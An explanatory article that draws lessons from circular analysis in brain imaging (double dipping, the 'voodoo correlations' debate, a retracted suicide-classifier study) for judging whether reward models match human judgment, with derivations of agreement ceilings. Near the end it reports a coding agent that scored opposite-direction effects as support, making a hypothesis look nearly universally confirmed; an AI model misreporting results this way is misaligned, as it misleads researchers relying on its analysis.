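# Testing whether a reward model matches human judgment: lessons from circular analysis in brain imaging

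## Brain decoding, reward models and the test they share

A reward model scores an AI system's responses, usually after training on records of which of two responses people preferred. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers, so it matters a lot whether the response people would pick gets the higher score. The usual evidence is accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the model scores the response people chose above the other one.

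Neuroscientists rely on the same kind of figure. They train a classifier, called a decoder, to predict a stimulus, task or judgment from recorded brain activity, and they treat its accuracy on new recordings as evidence that the activity carries information about what the person saw or did. Around 2009, several neuroscientists showed that many striking brain-imaging results were inflated because researchers had used the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. This error is called circular analysis or double dipping. Anyone judging whether a reward model matches human judgment can make the same error, and most of the remedies apply there too.

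### What a scanner records and how a decoder works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygenation, not the firing of neurons. Active neurons use more oxygen, but blood flow to the area normally rises by more than the extra use, and the surplus of oxygen-rich blood alters the magnetic signal. The signal changes are small. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people and found that in the regions that responded positively to mental arithmetic, the signal rose by 0.37%, while blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%.

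The scan divides the brain into voxels, small cubes that each have their own signal. A voxel is typically a little over two millimetres on a side. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one can hold about a million brain cells. One scan covers roughly 100,000 voxels, according to *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, one of the 2009 papers that set off the debate.

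Researchers still dispute what a voxel's signal means physiologically. Epp and colleagues reported that in about 40% of the voxels with significant signal changes, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, found that the oxygen estimates varied so much between participants that 77.2% of the voxels could not be confidently classified as moving in the same or opposite direction. Decoding doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, because a decoder needs only a signal that differs between conditions.

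*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the procedure with a hypothetical experiment. On each of many trials, a person in the scanner looks at one of two striped patterns, tilted in different directions. The researchers record the signal and select a set of voxels, here from part of the visual cortex. Each trial gives one number per voxel, so with *N* voxels it is a point in *N*-dimensional space. A linear classifier, the usual choice, multiplies each voxel's signal by a weight, adds the results and predicts the tilt from whether the total is above or below a threshold. The researchers set the weights using one part of the data (the training set) and count correct predictions on the rest (the test set). They repeat this until each part has served once as the test set, then check whether the average accuracy is above chance, which is 50% for two patterns.

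Researchers use a separate test set because of overfitting, which means that a model fitted to data is fitted partly to the noise. Overfitting is severe when there are many voxels and few trials. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points perfectly, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Researchers could therefore learn nothing about the brain from a perfect score on the training data.

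Decoders often have very few examples to learn from. In *A parietal region processing numerosity of observed actions*, the researchers tried to tell from brain scans whether a viewer had watched one action or three. For each split, they trained the decoder on eight scanning runs and tested it on the ninth, which gave 128 training samples and 16 test samples. Recordings from the same run share quirks, so leaving out a whole run, rather than a random handful of trials, helps avoid information leaks within a run. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* gives this as one reason for the practice.

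A score above chance shows that the voxels carry some information that separates the conditions, but identifying that information is much harder. Ritchie and colleagues mention that researchers decode the direction of motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from a neighbouring area in which most cells encode direction, so the decoder is probably not using the same information as the brain.

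### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer.

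To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every response a score *r* and makes the probability of a preference depend on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.8 (invented scores). The difference is 1.2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the Ramaphosa answer 77% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

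Training adjusts the model so that it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the person chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.46 if the person chose the other one. Training lowers the average penalty over all pairs.

A reward model resembles a brain decoder in how it is built. A developer typically takes a language model and replaces its output layer with a small layer that produces one number. This new layer gives a weight to each feature in the network's internal summary of the text. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 of these features. Liu and colleagues show that fitting only the new layer amounts to logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the difference between the feature lists of two texts.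 In practice, developers usually retrain the rest of the network too.

Lambert (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation of human preferences in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which seems about right. The formula gives each response a single score and treats disagreement as noise around it. If half of the annotators love a chatty answer and the other half can't stand it, the fitted probability that it is preferred will be near 50%, as it would be if none of them cared.

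Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure of success, is the share of response pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher. It ignores the size of the gap, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some benchmarks use a harder format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, so an accuracy of 78% in that format is not equivalent to 78% on pairs.

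The same measure works for an LLM judge, a language model that receives a prompt, two responses and written instructions, and picks the better response. Lambert reproduces an early set of these instructions, which tell the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses. He writes that judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks. The 2025 results of Malik and colleagues support this claim only at the very top, where a dedicated model led with 84.1% and two judges came next with 82.1% and 80.5%.

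The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer generates *N* responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developer uses the scores to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

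### How far the parallel goes

| | Brain decoding | Preference modelling |
|---|---|---|
| People who supply the data | Subjects | Annotators |
| What they respond to | Stimuli or tasks | Prompts, each with a pair of responses |
| What the label records | Which stimulus or task it was | Which response the annotator preferred |
| What one may choose among | Voxels | Models, checkpoints, prompts, test items |
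| Measure of success | Decoding accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |

Voxels and rival models share a row because they play the same part in the analysis, although a voxel is an input to the decoder and a rival model is not an input to anything. Each belongs to a large pool of candidates with noisy measurements, from which someone keeps the ones that look best. Kriegeskorte and colleagues define double dipping as using the same data for selection and for the analysis of what was selected, and they object to it whenever the result is not independent of the selection criterion. A developer who compares many models on a test set and then reports the winner's score on that same test set is double dipping in this sense.

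The two fields also differ in ways that affect which lessons matter most. Reward models train on tens of thousands of pairs or more, far more examples than most decoders; the study of observed actions had 128 samples. This makes overfitting during training a milder problem but does not remove it. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert reports that simply shuffling these pairs into the training data led to overfitting, because pairs that share a prompt are highly correlated. The number of pairs can therefore overstate how much data there is. Test sets are also much smaller than training sets; RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts.

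Imaging researchers and reward model developers also select different things. An imaging researcher who picks a few hundred voxels out of 100,000 can assemble a set that fits the labels by luck alone. Twenty versions of one reward model mostly make the same mistakes, so luck should account for much less of the best one's score. But preference modelling offers more occasions to choose. Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 reward models, and Lambert lists about twenty benchmarks on which a developer could test one. Someone free to choose which model and benchmark to present could raise the reported score considerably, even if each choice adds little.

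The labels also differ. The experimenter knows which striped pattern was on the screen, so a perfect decoder would score 100%. A preference label is one person's opinion, and another person might have given the opposite label.

The largest difference is that a decoding study normally ends with the accuracy figure, while a reward model is then used to train another model. Liu and colleagues warn that this training can exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving the responses. Malik and colleagues found that choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score does not ensure a good language model after RLHF. The closest parallel in neuroscience may be the brain–machine interface, in which a decoder moves a cursor or an artificial limb. Ritchie and colleagues note that engineers in that field draw no conclusions about how the brain works from a decoder's success. Developers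 of reward models have a similarly practical aim, but the claim that a model "matches human judgment" goes beyond that aim and needs evidence about the judgment as well as the performance.

### The imaging debates in brief

- 2009: Edward Vul and colleagues attacked what they called "voodoo correlations" between brain activity and personality or emotion, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues published their paper on double dipping.
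- 2009: Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of voxels at once.
- 2010: Critics from both of the first two disputes, which the blogger Neuroskeptic remembered as having "rocked the world of fMRI", joined forces with two statisticians; the result was Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*.
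- 2013: Katherine Button and colleagues argued that small samples made many findings in neuroscience unreliable.
- 2019: Button returned to circular analysis in a letter to *Nature Neuroscience*, which Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science* (2019) discusses.
- 2025: *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) carried the salmon's lesson over to research on the inner workings of AI systems, and argued that the statistical trouble there runs deeper than a missing correction.

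### The 78% example

Suppose a developer announces that its reward model agrees with human judgment 78% of the time. This example and its figures are invented. The test set holds 2,000 pairs of responses, four pairs for each of 500 prompts, and the model gave the higher score to the response the annotator preferred in 1,560 pairs. Forty annotators labelled 50 pairs each, and each pair was labelled by only one annotator. The developer knows from a separate exercise, in which two people judged the same pairs, that two annotators agree on 70% of pairs. The developer saved 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training, and the announced model is the best of the 20.

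Guessing would have got about 1,000 pairs right, so the model is well above chance. But the 2,000 pairs are not independent. If the model handles one prompt badly, it may get all four of that prompt's pairs wrong, and if one annotator has unusual tastes, 50 labels reflect them. The announcement also leaves open whether the same prompts or annotators were used for the training data, and whether the model was chosen from the 20 checkpoints using the same 2,000 pairs that produced the 78%.

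## How double dipping inflated brain-imaging results

A researcher who uses the same data to choose where to look for an effect and to measure it may exaggerate a real effect or find a large one where there is none. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated both errors in 2009, each time by running a widely used kind of analysis on data for which they already knew the right answer.

### Decoding random numbers

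They began with real scans. People looked at pictures of objects and did one of two tasks: they judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The question was whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps people recognise objects, carries information about the category of the object and about the task. The analysis went like this:

1. Take all the scanning runs together, and keep every voxel in the region whose signal differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001.
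2. Split the runs, using the odd ones for training and the even ones for testing.
3. In each half, average the activity pattern for each condition.
4. For each pair of conditions, give a test pattern the label of whichever training pattern it correlates with more strongly.

Accuracy was above 90% for both the category and the task. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated all four steps, they got about the same accuracies. Most readers would miss this problem because of the clean split in step 2.

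The fault is in step 1, which uses the even runs as well as the odd ones. Among thousands of random voxels, some happen to be higher in one condition than another in both halves of the data. These voxels are the most likely to pass a test on all the runs combined, because a voxel that goes up in one half and down in the other averages out and fails. The training and test data therefore agree by luck in the selected voxels, which is enough for a decoder to score well.

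Kriegeskorte and colleagues then selected the voxels without using the test runs. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant, which agreed with an earlier study. The circular analysis had put both accuracies on the real scans above 90%, so they gave no way to tell the exaggerated but real category effect from the unsupported task effect.

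### A false difference in a real region

Kriegeskorte and colleagues built a second case in which the selection was statistically sound, because one might blame the loose threshold in the first analysis. A threshold of p < 0.001 isn't strict when there are many voxels and several comparisons for each. They simulated a scan of 30 × 30 × 20 voxels at 200 time points, with four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to A and B but not to C or D. The rest was smoothed noise.

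They searched the whole volume for clusters of voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a threshold strict enough that noise alone would produce a false cluster in only 5% of searches. The search found the right region. They then averaged the signal over that region, in the same data, and compared A with B. The true difference was zero, so a valid test would have found a difference at p < 0.05 in about five of 100 simulations and at p < 0.01 in about one. Their test found a difference in 20 simulations at p < 0.05 and in nine at p < 0.01.

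The extra false results came from voxels at the edges of the region. A voxel there is more likely to be included if noise happened to raise its response to A, and the same noise then raises the region's average for A. Selection does not raise the average for B in this way. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues defined the region with independent data, the false difference disappeared.

This distortion is milder than the one in the decoding analysis, probably because a region has to be one connected block. Picking individual voxels from anywhere allows far more ways to fit the noise.

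To find out how common the practice was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. A paper's main claim might not depend on its circular analysis, and they could not measure how large each distortion was, so they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. They thought incentives favoured the practice, and called circularity "the error that beautifies results", because selection biases the results towards what the researcher hoped to see.

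### Why the correlations had to be high

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) began with published correlations that looked too high. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and distress at social rejection. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech. Because brain scans and personality questionnaires are both noisy, Vul and colleagues estimated that even a perfect underlying relationship should usually yield a measured correlation of no more than about 0.74.

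The published descriptions of the methods were too short to explain the figures, so the researchers behind 55 articles, which together reported 274 significant correlations, were emailed for details. The researchers behind 53 of the articles replied. For 28 of those articles, they had computed a separate correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

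Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on random, unrelated data. They ran 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and one personality score. In each experiment they kept the voxels that correlated positively with the score at p < 0.01 and averaged them. The averages correlated very highly with the score, and a plot of one against the other looked like a solid finding. Researchers often printed such plots to show that their result didn't depend on a few unusual people, but selecting voxels this way produces a tidy plot even when there is no real correlation.

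A short calculation shows why the figure can't come out low. For a correlation *r* measured in *n* people, the test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), which rearranges to r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

With ten people, a one-sided test at p < 0.01 requires *t* to be above 2.90, which means *r* must be above 2.90 / √(2.90² + 8), or about 0.72. Voxels with lower correlations are excluded from the reported set. About 100 of the 10,000 random voxels will pass by chance, with an average correlation of about 0.78. Averaging their signals raises the correlation to around 0.99, because their chance match with the personality score is nearly all these voxels have in common, and the rest of the noise mostly cancels. A researcher using this procedure therefore either reports a very high correlation or finds no voxels to report.

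The same filter would apply to a real relationship. If the true correlation in some region were 0.3, the published figure would include only the voxels where noise had raised the measured correlation above 0.72.

Vul and colleagues gave an example from investing. Temperatures at a weather station on Adak Island in Alaska predicted the daily movements of a set of stocks with a correlation of −0.87. They had chosen the stocks by checking 3,315 of them over ten trading days and keeping those that fitted best.

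Selection can also create a false difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, activity in the insula correlated with self-rated jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In a part of the temporal lobe, the correlations were −0.07 in men and 0.88 in women. The researchers had picked the insula location because activity there correlated with jealousy in men, and the temporal location because activity there correlated with jealousy in women. Only the two high correlations were circular, so random data could have produced the same apparent difference between men and women.

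### Correcting for many tests does not help

Neuroscientists knew that testing thousands of voxels produces false alarms, so they routinely raised their thresholds. This reduces the chance of reporting an effect where none exists, but Vul and colleagues showed by simulation that stricter thresholds inflate the size of reported effects even more.

The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so a rate of 5% over 10,000 voxels becomes 0.0005% per voxel. In the ten-person example, a voxel then needs a correlation above about 0.96 to pass. Any voxel that passes is probably not a fluke, but its reported correlation will be at least about 0.96 whatever the true correlation is.

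### When selection is harmless

Almost every imaging study selects which data to analyze, and much of this selection does no harm. Of the 53 articles Vul and colleagues surveyed, 45 reported choosing voxels by their activity, and all 45 used the same data to compute the correlation. Ten of these had chosen voxels by comparing two tasks within each person, without using the personality score. Vul and colleagues did not object to this method, because noise that makes a voxel respond more to one task does not tend to correlate with people's questionnaire answers.

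What matters is whether the selection would favour one result over another if there were no effect at all.

| How the researcher selects voxels | What the researcher then measures in the same data | Biased? |
|---|---|---|
| By anatomy, such as all of the amygdala | Any response | No |
| By a task comparison within each person | Correlation with a personality score across people | No |
| By correlation with a personality score | The same correlation | Yes |
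| By a stronger response to A than to D | The difference between A and B | Yes |
| By any difference between conditions in all runs | Decoding accuracy on some of those runs | Yes |
| By the combined response to A and B | The difference between A and B | Depends on the design |

Researchers often assumed that the design in the last row was safe. The sum A + B and the difference A − B are orthogonal contrasts, meaning that if one writes them as lists of weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the products of the matching weights add up to zero. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that this does not make the two measurements independent. If each trial has independent noise with variance σ², and the experiment has *n*_A trials of one condition and *n*_B of the other, then the noise in the sum and the noise in the difference have a covariance of

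σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B

The covariance is zero only when A and B have the same number of trials. Suppose A has 40 trials and B has 10 (invented numbers). The covariance is then σ²(0.025 − 0.1), or −0.075σ². The average for B is noisier, so when a voxel is selected by luck, it is usually because noise raised its response to B, which makes A − B too low.

For designs with more conditions, the general check is whether c_selectionᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹c_test equals zero, where *X* is the matrix that describes the experiment and the two *c*'s are the lists of weights. Even a design that passes can have a small bias, because the noise in fMRI is correlated from one moment to the next. Researchers who rely on this kind of independence should therefore probably show that it holds for their design.

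### What the critics and defenders established

The paper by Vul and colleagues first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and the published version appeared alongside several commentaries, some of them hostile. In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out that even the commentators who defended existing practice conceded that the correlations were inflated. The two sides disagreed about what the figures had been for, how large the inflation was, and how much it mattered.

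Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that the studies had used only one inferential step, in which the researcher tests every voxel in the brain against a corrected threshold and reports the voxels that pass as the finding. On this account, the correlation reported afterwards only describes those voxels, and Vul et al. had mistaken the way researchers plotted their data for the way they drew conclusions. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, drew a related distinction between inference, which tests whether an effect exists, and estimation, which measures how large it is. They thought the call to retract or restate results had cast unfair suspicion on sound methods of inference.

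This is a sound defence of the claim that an effect exists, as long as the researchers set the threshold correctly. Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search can identify voxels with a correlation above zero, and admitted that their simulations of pure noise may have led readers to think the whole literature was noise. They also withdrew the suggestion that any particular correlation was impossible.

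But some researchers set the threshold incorrectly. In several articles, they accepted any cluster of ten adjoining voxels that each passed p < 0.005, believing that this kept the false-alarm rate per voxel below one in a million. Vul and colleagues ran a simulation with the scan settings of one of these studies, and noise alone produced such a cluster in nearly 100% of runs. A valid threshold would have required a cluster of 41 voxels. The mistake seems to have come from applying a published table for single, lightly smoothed slices to heavily smoothed whole-brain data. Vul and colleagues stressed that most of the articles did not make this mistake.

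The claim that the correlations were only descriptive is much weaker. Vul and colleagues found researchers in the literature who used them to measure how strong a relationship was. One group wrote that brain activity accounted for 74% of the variation in how accurately people sense their own bodies, against 16% for a questionnaire. Only the 74% came from a circular analysis. Another researcher called his own correlations "insanely strong" in a university press bulletin.

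Nobody could say how large the inflation was in general. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager compared the average circular correlation with the average non-circular one and concluded that the gap was modest. Vul and colleagues rejected the comparison, partly because journals prefer significant results, so the non-circular correlations were probably too high as well. The only reliable method is to measure the effect again without the circularity. When they wrote their reply, Vul and colleagues knew of one such reanalysis, by Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell by about half, from 66% to 31%. But one reanalysis is little evidence of how inflated the results were across the 28 circular articles in the survey.

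Sample size was another point of dispute. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager objected that the noise simulation used ten people, whereas the studies averaged 18. By the formula above, the cut-off at p < 0.01 with 18 people is about 0.54, so pure noise would be much less likely to yield a correlation of 0.8. Vul and colleagues answered that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 averaged only 12 people, and none had more than 16. Tal Yarkoni mainly blamed small samples rather than circularity. Circularity can't be the whole explanation, because even among the studies with no circular selection, the smaller ones reported larger correlations. Still, of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses.

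In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, the statisticians Lindquist and Gelman took the inflation for granted and doubted that any relationship between brain and behaviour is exactly zero. If they are right, the defenders established only the less interesting claim, that a correlation exists. With enough data, a correlation of 0.02 would pass a test against zero, but knowing that it exists would tell a psychologist very little. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition”*, observed that the error was a selection bias, neither new nor unique to brain imaging. Vul and colleagues traced it back to 1950, when the psychometrician Edward Cureton obtained a high "validity" from random numbers, a result he dismissed as "Baloney!" He had picked test questions by how well they predicted an outcome,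 then measured the accuracy of the resulting test on the same data.

### A procedure for avoiding circularity

Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out a policy that a researcher can follow in order:

1. Ask whether selection is necessary. Testing every location and reporting all of them, with a correction for the number of tests, avoids the problem entirely.
2. If selection is necessary, ask whether it could affect the result when there is no true effect. If one can demonstrate that it couldn't, as with a region defined by anatomy, use all the data for both selection and measurement. Splitting the data would only waste some of it.
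3. Otherwise, divide the data into independent sets. In fMRI, they suggest putting the odd runs in one set and the even runs in the other.
4. Do all the selecting and all the training on one set. Anything goes here, including trying many models and choosing by the very quantity one wants to report.
5. Measure the result on the other set, and do not go back to step 4 after seeing it. Someone who adjusts the analysis and measures again on the same test set has started to double dip.
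6. If the data are too scarce for a single split, use cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Repeat the selection from scratch in every round, without the part that is about to serve as the test.
7. If none of this is possible, simulate the effect of the selection on the result, or mark the biased figures clearly as circular. Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard a mere acknowledgement as a last resort.

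Step 6 is easy to get wrong because cross-validation software will rotate the test set even if the researcher has already made the selection using all the data.

Vul and colleagues had a good answer to researchers who worry that splitting wastes too much data. For correlations across people, the split can be made within each person's scans. With eight runs per person, four can be used to find the voxels and four to measure the correlation. This keeps the number of people the same but makes each person's measurement noisier by a factor of about 1.4. The final test needs no correction for thousands of voxels because it is a single test. Splitting this way does not show that the result would hold for new people, and Vul and colleagues conceded that showing this might require splitting by person.

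### The classifier of suicidal thoughts

Eight years after these papers, Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that they could identify young adults with suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy. The finding made international headlines. For the main analysis, the researchers selected 34 of 79 volunteers, 17 with suicidal thoughts and 17 without, based on the quality of their scans. In the scanner, each person thought about 30 words, such as "death", "cruelty" and "carefree", for three seconds at a time.

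The test looked like proper cross-validation. The researchers trained the classifier on 33 people, used it to predict which group the remaining person belonged to, and repeated this for all 34. The classifier correctly classified 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 others.

The classifier used only the six words, out of 30, and the five brain locations that best separated the groups. To choose the words, the researchers started with the single most useful one, then kept adding whichever word helped most, and stopped when another word lowered the accuracy. A search that ends with six words this way compares 189 sets of words (30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25, and 24 attempts at a seventh). They chose the locations in a similar way. With 34 people, each extra lucky prediction raises accuracy by about three percentage points, so a search this wide can gain a lot from noise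 if it includes the people later used to test the classifier.

The researchers offered two further checks. First, they trained the classifier on about half of the people and tested it on the rest, with 76% accuracy, but this wouldn't remove the bias if the words and locations came from the earlier search. Second, they tested the classifier on 21 people with suicidal thoughts whose scans had been too noisy for the main analysis, and reported 87% accuracy. But they compared these people with the same 17 controls whose data they had already used to build the classifier, so almost half of the people in this "replication" were not new.

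Dukart, Weis and colleagues criticised the study in the same journal in *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry* (2021), and called for realistic clinical samples and stricter technical procedures. The decisive critique came from Timothy Verstynen, also at Carnegie Mellon, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), Verstynen went back to the paper in 2020 because he wanted an example for his data science students. He noticed that it described the choice of features inconsistently, and suspected that information about the held-out people had leaked into the model. Kording spent a month with the published code and couldn't reproduce the result. They submitted their critique to the journal that summer.

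The retraction followed in April 2023. In their *Retraction Note*, Just, Pan and colleagues (2023) explained that they had confirmed the flaw while revising their response to the critique. Their stepwise method had overestimated the accuracy because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". They did not give a corrected accuracy, but said that they would try to show the method's value with new data. Whether brain scans contain information about suicidal thoughts is therefore about as uncertain as it was before 2017.

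The mistake was the same as in the decoding of random numbers. The researchers split the data cleanly, but only after the selection. They were experienced, the paper had passed peer review at a prominent journal, and the 2009 papers had described the error in detail. Access to the code was probably decisive, because Verstynen could only suspect the problem from the text. Even so, the journal left the paper in place for more than two years after receiving the critique.

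### How common the error is now

The 42% figure describes papers from 2008, so quoting it as a current rate would be a mistake. Verstynen and Simon Eickhoff, one of the 2021 critics, both told Retraction Watch that the field had become more robust. Verstynen thought the suicide paper probably couldn't get published today, but that "probably a lot of studies" from the same period have similar problems. Both are well placed to judge, but these are their impressions rather than a count of papers.

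Psychiatry may not have solved the problem. *Machine Learning for Suicide Prediction and Prevention*, an undated conference abstract, refers to systematic reviews that found a high risk of bias in most of the field's prediction models, partly because of data leakage and improper cross-validation. The abstract is weak evidence, and it gives no rate for double dipping because "high risk of bias" covers much more than circular selection.

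In a larger and more recent count, Rubinov's *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* estimated that circular analysis had affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade. These studies present something already known as a discovery because they test a new idea only against a weak alternative, which is a different error from fitting noise. In Rubinov's example, a researcher might propose that the brain resembles the universe, since both contain billions of interacting elements arranged in clusters. The resemblance will look significant when compared with a random network, but it should look unremarkable when compared with a model that already includes what neuroscientists know about how neurons connect.

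Testing on fresh data, the usual remedy for double dipping, does not help here because the resemblance is real, though redundant, and would appear every time. Rubinov's remedy is to generate artificial data that match everything already known but are otherwise random, then test whether the new feature is stronger in the real brain than in those data.

Researchers now also give analyses to AI agents, which can quickly try many versions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, warn that agents may repeat the human habit of selective analysis. In the system they built, the researcher fixes the question and the permitted analyses in advance, and certain checks must pass before anything runs. One check is that no information about the features leaks between the parts of a cross-validation.

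In their own trial, the researchers tested whether schizophrenia alters connections between brain networks more than connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the scoring and counted every statistically significant result as support for the hypothesis, even when the effect ran in the opposite direction. This made support appear nearly universal. The automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer found it by reading the code. After correction, 12 of the 24 comparisons favoured the hypothesis.

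## Stating the claim and finding the highest score possible

Vul and colleagues became suspicious of the brain-imaging correlations because so many exceeded the limit set by measurement noise. The same check works for a reward model if we state whose judgment the model is claimed to match and estimate how often those people agree with one another.

### Correlations above the limit

Noise in two measurements lowers the correlation between them. Psychologists describe the noise by a measure's reliability, which is roughly its correlation with a repeat of itself. A reliability of 1 means that there is no noise. The correlation one should expect to observe is

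r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_A × reliability_B)

Vul and colleagues took their reliabilities from earlier studies. Scales for the five main personality traits had reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.78. Scans of the amygdala's response to fearful faces, repeated after two weeks, had a reliability between 0.4 and 0.7. Vul and colleagues assumed 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for scans, which was fairly generous. With those values, even a perfect true correlation would give an expected measured correlation of √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they print it as 0.74). A perfect correlation is far-fetched, because it would require one brain area to account for the whole trait.

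The limit applies to the average correlation over many repetitions, so a small study can exceed it by luck. But luck lowers correlations about as often as it raises them, and double dipping kept only the results that luck had raised.

Researchers still use the formula. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe a street looks with the average of several people's ratings. One person's rating had a reliability of 0.138, which would cap the correlation at √0.138, or 0.37. Averaging the ratings raised the cap to about 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.26, so noisy ratings explain only part of its low score.

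### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

Suppose 80% of a population prefers one response to another, and the label comes from a random member of that population. A model does best by choosing the more popular response, which will match the label 80% of the time. The agreement ceiling is the majority's share averaged over all the pairs in the test. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the ceiling the same way for emotion labels for text.

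A test set with one label per pair does not reveal these shares. It is easier to measure *A*, the share of pairs on which two independent people from the population agree, and *A* limits where the ceiling can be:

1. For each pair, let *p* be the share of people who prefer the more popular response, and let *d* = 2*p* − 1 be its lead over the other response. The lead runs from 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone agrees).
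2. The best expected accuracy on the pair is *p* = (1 + *d*)/2, so the ceiling is (1 + the mean of *d*)/2.
3. Two people agree if both choose the more popular response or both choose the other. The probability is p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. The mean of d² is therefore 2*A* − 1.
4. Because *d* is never above 1, d² is never larger than *d*, so the mean of *d* is at least 2*A* − 1. The mean of *d* is also at most the square root of the mean of d², which is √(2A − 1).

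Putting these limits into step 2 gives

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

In the 78% example, *A* is 0.70, so the ceiling lies between 70% and 81.6%. It is 70% if everyone agrees on 40% of the pairs and the population splits evenly on the other 60%. Two people then agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the rest, and the best possible model matches a person's judgment equally often. The ceiling is 81.6% if every pair splits 81.6 to 18.4. Two people still agree 70% of the time, but the best model picks the majority's answer on every pair.

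If the disagreement is all on evenly split pairs, the developer's 78% is eight points higher than any model should get. If every pair splits 81.6 to 18.4, the same score means the model chose the more popular response on about 94% of pairs, which is close to perfect.

Collecting a third label per pair would not distinguish the two cases. With two options, the share of pairs on which all three people agree is always 1.5*A* − 0.5. Four people would all agree on 47.5% of pairs in the first case and 44.5% in the second, a difference that is hard to detect. With ten people, the shares would be 40% and 13%, so ten labels each on a modest sample of pairs should be enough.

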